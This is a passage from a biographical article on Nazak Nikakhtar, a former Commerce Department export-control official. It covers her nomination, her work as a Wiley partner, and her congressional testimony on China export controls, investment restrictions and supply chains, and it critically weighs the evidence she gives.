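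Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, feared that it would free people to distribute designs for 3D-printed guns. Under Commerce's rules, information was no longer subject to export control once published. He asked whether BIS could stop Americans from posting such designs online and, if not, whether it would change the rules.

She confirmed in a written answer that, under the regulations as they stood, information on a publicly available website counted as "published" and was not subject to them. She also said that BIS would not decontrol the technology, because it would require licences for technology used to produce firearms. Although both statements were accurate, together they meant that a person might need a licence to email a design abroad but not to post it on a public website. She said she was discussing the provision with other agencies but did not commit to changing it.

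Commerce changed it in the final rule of January 2020, after she had left. The rule kept control over certain gun files ready to use in a 3D printer, even if someone posted them online.

Menendez also asked Nikakhtar to have the bureau voluntarily tell Congress about proposed firearms sales before approving them. When she offered to work with any member who wished to be involved, he replied that this had no value if he did not know a sale was under consideration. At the end of the hearing, he warned that he would try to impede the nominations on the Senate floor if he did not get substantive answers. Nikakhtar later wrote that the law did not require the bureau to notify Congress and that the bureau would comply if Congress changed the law, but she did not agree to do so voluntarily.

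### Departure and the end of the nomination

Neither Nikakhtar nor Commerce said why she decided to give up the duties. A department spokesman said she would continue to advance the administration's trade and national security priorities as Assistant Secretary. She told Reuters that she was "really proud to have served".

Unnamed people gave Reuters differing accounts of her time there. One said that divisions inside the bureau may have hampered her efforts to define policy, and that she was known for a hard line on China. She was also said to put national security first so aggressively that she often clashed with industry. Another person said she had been very open to meeting companies. These accounts are compatible, because an official can listen to exporters and still refuse their requests, but they don't establish why she left.

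Her nomination, still before the Senate, had already run into trouble because two senators wanted to see the unpublished car-import report first. The committee moved faster on Paul Shmotolokha, an Export-Import Bank nominee who had appeared beside her, and sent his nomination to the full Senate on 18 June, according to a U.S. Senate list of pending nominations.

Under Senate Rule XXXI, nominations that the Senate has not acted on by the end of a session go back to the President unless senators unanimously agree to keep them (Congressional Research Service, *Return of Nominations to the President Under Senate Rule XXXI*). Senators agreed to keep Nikakhtar's on 19 December 2019. The Congressional Record's *Nominations in Status Quo* (2019) lists only her and Shmotolokha from the June hearing.

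Trump did not withdraw her nomination or choose anyone else for the post in 2020. Her name does not appear in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents' *Nominations Submitted to the Senate* (2020), which lists the year's civilian nominations and withdrawals. The Senate adjourned for the last time in that Congress on 3 January 2021, according to the Congressional Record (2021). Under the rule, her nomination would have lapsed then at the latest, 16 months after she had stopped doing the job.

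## Law practice at Wiley and public commentary since 2021

Nikakhtar returned to private practice soon after leaving government. On 16 February 2021 the Washington law firm Wiley Rein announced that she had joined as a partner and would co-chair its national security practice with Daniel Pickard. Alan Price, chair of the firm's trade practice, said in *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Senior Commerce Department Official, Joins Wiley* that its lawyers had already worked extensively with her.

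By April 2022 she described herself as chair of Wiley's national security practice. She used the same title in February 2024, although a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography that month listed her as co-chair of both that practice and the firm's CFIUS practice. Her work also covers trade disputes, customs, export controls, sanctions and supply chains. She represents companies in CFIUS reviews and before Team Telecom, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign involvement in US telecommunications. Wiley describes her work by industry and type of case, without naming clients.

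Outside the firm, she is commissioner for export controls on Purdue University's Global Technology Security Commission and a senior fellow at Purdue's Center for Technology Diplomacy. She is also a strategic adviser to the Silverado Policy Accelerator and has sat on the Syracuse law school's board of advisers since 2024.

The subjects Nikakhtar discusses publicly overlap heavily with Wiley's business. New licensing rules and investment reviews create work for the lawyers who advise on them, and limits on imports can help American manufacturers that hire trade lawyers. Wiley lists drones, semiconductors and critical minerals among the industries she knows, and she has spoken publicly about all three. Her written statements carry a notice that the views are hers, not those of the firm or its clients. The overlap is a good reason to check her evidence, but it does not explain her views, many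 of which she had already expressed as an official.

### American money in Chinese companies

A month after joining Wiley, she testified to the commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. In *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021), she argued that American investors were helping to fund China's military build-up. She reasoned that because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state, money invested in almost any of them could benefit the armed forces.

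She said that Americans had more than $2.3 trillion invested in mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies at the end of 2020. Nearly $49 billion of this was in companies on the Entity List, and nearly $48 billion was in companies that the Defense Department had identified as Communist Chinese military companies. She noted that the latter amount equalled 27% of China's official defence budget.

That comparison exaggerates the effect. The $48 billion is the value of investments built up over years, while the budget is a single year's spending. An American who buys a share on a stock exchange usually pays another investor rather than the company, though demand for its shares can make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Her figure for new share offerings, about $11.7 billion raised by Chinese companies in the United States in 2020, is a better guide to new money, but she did not say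 how much of it went to firms with military links.

She also thought the Defense Department's list, which then had 44 companies, was far too short. A week earlier, a federal court had temporarily blocked the listing of the smartphone maker Xiaomi for lack of evidence. She proposed that Congress allow a listing whenever officials had "reasonable cause to believe" that a company qualified, the lower standard used for the Entity List. She also suggested that Chinese law by itself could justify listing most Chinese companies in strategic sectors, with no further fact-finding. This would speed up listings, including mistaken ones. It would also make the list less informative, because a missile maker would appear alongside companies whose only link to the army is that they operate under Chinese law, with nothing to distinguish them.

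Nikakhtar also proposed reviewing American investment in high-risk countries, much as CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. By 2022 she wanted such reviews to cover transfers of factories, engineers and know-how as well as money. Treasury rules on some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and artificial intelligence took effect in January 2025, but they were narrower than what she had asked for.

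### Supply chains and import duties

In April 2022 she returned to the commission with *Challenging China's Trade Practices* (2022). She gave much the same account to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 11 May in *Threats to U.S. National Security* (2022). She said the United States depended on China for 80% of its critical minerals, 75% of its lithium-ion battery cells and 20% to 23% of its chips. China could use this dependence to force concessions, so she wanted the United States and its allies to move their supply chains elsewhere.

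She put the short-run cost to the United States at about 1% of national output, with substantial gains after three to five years, but gave no source for either estimate. She also said that it would take 10 to 20 years to recreate the chip industry in China and Taiwan, so in that industry, at least, much of the gain would have to come later than she suggested.

Her Senate statement also discussed the non-market economy method, which she had applied at ITA and argued over in the catfish cases. Nikakhtar said that duties on Chinese goods were too low because cheap Chinese exports had pushed down prices in nearly every possible surrogate country. This is plausible for a material such as steel, where Chinese output affects prices worldwide. It is less plausible for labour or electricity, which Commerce also has to value, and Commerce may already disregard prices it believes are dumped or subsidised.

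Nikakhtar wanted more tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign practices. The new targets would include Chinese overcapacity, cyberattacks and barriers to foreign companies. The government had collected well over $100 billion from such tariffs since 2018, and she proposed spending the revenue on an "Innovation Fund" for American high-technology industries.

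She also proposed making Chinese exporters legally liable for the tariffs, to relieve American importers of the burden. Importers could still bear some of the cost, however, because exporters could raise their prices.

### The case for tighter export controls

Nikakhtar made her fullest case for tighter controls to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 11 May 2023, in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023). Taken together with her Senate statement of a year earlier, the argument runs as follows:

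1. A Chinese company that buys American technology may pass it to the armed forces. Chinese law requires companies to serve the state's security aims, and American officials cannot properly check what buyers do with their purchases.
2. By buying technology, China quickly gets what American companies spent years and large sums developing.
3. Sales to China have not kept the United States ahead, because Chinese subsidies far exceed what any American company earns there.
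4. Existing controls cover few exports, and BIS approves most of the licences that companies request.

She concluded that the United States should normally refuse to let sensitive technology go to China, while investing more in innovation at home. She called this a "block" and "run faster" approach, in contrast to the traditional policy of selling to China and using the revenue to stay ahead.

Her main military example was hypersonic weapons. She said chip technology from one American company, which she did not name, had helped China race ahead of the United States. As evidence of China's wider progress, she cited an Australian research institute's finding that China led in 37 of 44 key technologies. That study counted influential research papers, so it does not show that China had better products or that American exports were responsible for its lead. If China does lead in most of these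 fields, American export controls on them would achieve less.

The licensing figures are weaker evidence than she suggested. She said only about 0.7% of US exports to China needed a licence, but much of that trade is in goods such as soybeans, which no one proposes to control. She also objected that BIS denied no more than 1.7% of applications worldwide in any year from 2017 to 2021. The largest approved category each year was military aircraft and related items, which the US refuses to license for China as a matter of policy, so the worldwide rate is a poor guide to how often BIS denies exports to Chinese buyers.

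Nikakhtar put the approval rate for China at "well over 90%". That is higher than the worldwide rate of about 86%, but her figure may exclude applications that BIS returned without a decision. In 2019, when she ran the bureau for about half the year, BIS approved 85.7% of applications and denied 0.9%. The rates were similar in the years before and after.

Nikakhtar's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because BIS did not publish which items went to which kinds of Chinese buyer, and Congress cannot judge whether the approvals were safe without that information. She asked for these details and for plain-language descriptions of each control, since only an engineer could reliably tell what many of the controls covered.

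### What she would change

Her central proposal was a "presumption of denial", under which BIS would by default refuse licences to export sensitive technology to China or to supply any company on the Entity List. At the time, BIS reviewed many applications to supply Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, case by case. It presumed approval for AVIC, a state-owned maker of military aircraft.

Nikakhtar wanted the Entity List to cover listed companies' affiliates automatically, since a listed company can otherwise buy through an affiliate. ITA already uses an ownership test in import cases, where 25% government ownership normally amounts to control and 5% to affiliation. Exporters would have to investigate their buyers, which could be difficult where a listed company held only a small stake. In September 2025 BIS adopted a much narrower rule that covered companies at least half owned by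 listed ones. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

Another gap concerned parts inside finished products. BIS might require a licence to send an advanced chip to China but not to send a gaming computer containing the same chip. She proposed that controls on the chip should still apply when it is inside another product, as they already do for parts covered by the State Department's weapons rules.

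She also wanted BIS to stop licensing sensitive exports to China until Beijing allowed proper end-use checks. American officials had to ask permission in advance, sometimes waited weeks, and then had only a few hours on site. She pointed out that the same Chinese ministry let ITA officials carry out full audits in antidumping cases, and inferred that it was hiding export violations. The ministry may instead have allowed those audits because exporters that cooperate can win lower duties. Even so, US officials had little basis for trusting the promises of buyers they could not inspect.

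In 2019, she had left open how broadly to define emerging technologies. She later gave a partial answer, proposing to limit licence requirements to the most dangerous destinations so that a broad definition would not burden trade with allies. She called artificial intelligence a "perfect example" of a technology with both valuable and dangerous uses. Under her proposal, a broad definition would mainly burden companies that sell to China, and goods could still reach China through countries outside the rule.

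Her position on published information also changed. In 2019 she had not committed to ending the exemption for material on public websites. In 2023 she called it flawed and proposed requiring a licence to publish the most sensitive technology. She did not discuss the difficulty that American courts rarely let the government require permission to publish.

She criticised the chip controls of October 2022 as too narrow. They restricted equipment for making advanced chips, but she said Chinese factories could use much of the equipment still on sale to make both older and more advanced chips. She also warned that China was building too much capacity for older chips, which account for about 95% of the industry's manufacturing revenue and go into cars, power systems and weapons. A flood of cheap Chinese chips could drive American and allied producers out of that market.

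### Objections and her replies

American chip companies argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Nikakhtar made a similar point to senators in 2019. In July 2020 she still acknowledged in testimony that high-technology companies earned substantial revenue in China, but she treated this as a weakness that Beijing could exploit. By 2022 she was arguing that companies could replace Chinese sales with sales at home and to allies.

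She did not estimate how much revenue they could replace or how soon. A company that could easily sell more chips in Germany or Japan would presumably be doing so already. In her warning about older chips, she herself said that revenue from them funds the development of advanced ones, so the disagreement is about whether other customers or the government could make up the loss.

A related objection is that strict controls would drive American companies abroad. Nikakhtar replied in 2023 that no other country matched the United States for legal protection, stability and infrastructure, and that Europe had an energy crisis while parts of Asia faced military threats. This is a fair answer to the concern that whole companies would leave, but it does not address the possibility that a company would move one product line or research team, or that foreign rivals would take American companies' customers.

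Other critics doubt that controls work without allies. At the May 2023 hearing, Representative Jason Crow, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the Biden administration's coalition-building and pointed to support from Japan and the Netherlands, according to WTTL's *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said at another House hearing that controls work best when allies apply them too, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Spars Over China Export Controls*.

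Nikakhtar favoured joint controls in 2019, but by 2022 she thought the United States should act first where necessary and trust its allies to follow. She cited Huawei as evidence, saying that after Washington restricted sales to the company in 2019, allied countries quietly cut back their own sales without being legally required to, and Huawei's smartphone business collapsed.

Her account leaves out an important cause. In 2020 Commerce extended its Huawei controls to chips made abroad with American technology, which barred foreign factories from supplying Huawei with many of them. Nikakhtar later recommended wider use of a similar rule. The Huawei case shows that the United States can sometimes force foreign companies to comply when it controls a technology they need, but it is much weaker evidence that allies will follow by choice.

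The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Report* (2024) also called for controls on technologies before they became weapons. But its most ambitious scenario, which would make China's chip plans prohibitively expensive, included controls by a handful of American allies.

Controls may also encourage China to make its own substitutes. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional hearing that China was racing to build a chip industry "across the entire supply chain", though he thought the controls had gained some time. Nikakhtar in effect answers that China wants self-sufficiency anyway and that American technology helps it get there sooner.

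This answer is more convincing for chipmaking machines than for chips. A machine can help a Chinese factory replace American products, but a company that buys finished chips may have to keep buying them. In 2021 Nikakhtar said that China had not cut off critical minerals because it still depended on American chip technology. If she was right, refusing to sell chips to China would give it less reason to keep supplying those minerals.

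She predicted that China would catch up in chips in as little as four to five years and then withhold the minerals. She was right that China would use minerals as leverage, but it did so before catching up. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several rare earths in April 2025, while its chipmakers still lacked the most advanced manufacturing machines.

The most sweeping criticism is that the controls have failed. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told a House hearing in May 2025 that they had "utterly been futile". He said China kept advancing through loopholes, third countries and subsidies while American companies lost markets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

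Nikakhtar agrees that China gets round the rules, but concludes that the United States should close the gaps. She has called enforcement inside China "nearly impossible". That difficulty supports her preference for refusing licences, since officials would have fewer buyers to monitor, but it also means that stricter rules could do little against smuggling or sales through other countries.

### Chinese hardware in American systems

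On 1 February 2024 Nikakhtar told the commission in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) that the government was neglecting the problem of what Americans buy from China, which export controls do not limit. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, had been on the Entity List since December 2020, yet its products still accounted for over 70% of commercial drone use in the United States. She said this kept American drone makers out of the market. She wanted the government to use existing laws on forced labour to block imports of DJI's products and impose sanctions on the company.

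She gave similar examples from telecommunications. Congress had set aside $1.9 billion to help small companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their networks, but the full cost was more than double that. By May 2023, work had not begun on 15% of the approved projects. Congress made about $3 billion more available in December 2024.

Citing the data company Govini, she said that about 41% of the supply chains for US weapon systems and military infrastructure relied on Chinese semiconductors, and that each aircraft carrier contained more than 5,000 of them. Defence contractors say that they cannot trace every part through several layers of suppliers. Nikakhtar, a former government auditor, rejected this argument. She proposed that companies start with a list of a product's materials, ignore items such as wires and plastic, and trace only the hardware that someone could tamper with. This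 would be much cheaper than tracing everything, though she did not estimate the cost.

Her evidence shows dependence on Chinese parts more clearly than it shows sabotage. She said that Chinese hardware contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access, but most of her examples concerned who had made the equipment or what it might be able to do. One example was a reported attempt in 2021 to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida. She acknowledged that investigators never publicly identified a culprit.

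She also quoted the FBI director's warning from the day before that Chinese hackers were positioning themselves in American infrastructure to cause harm. The warning is better evidence of hostile intent, but it does not show that the hackers got in through Chinese hardware. Many of the routers the hackers had taken over were old models from Cisco and Netgear, both American companies.
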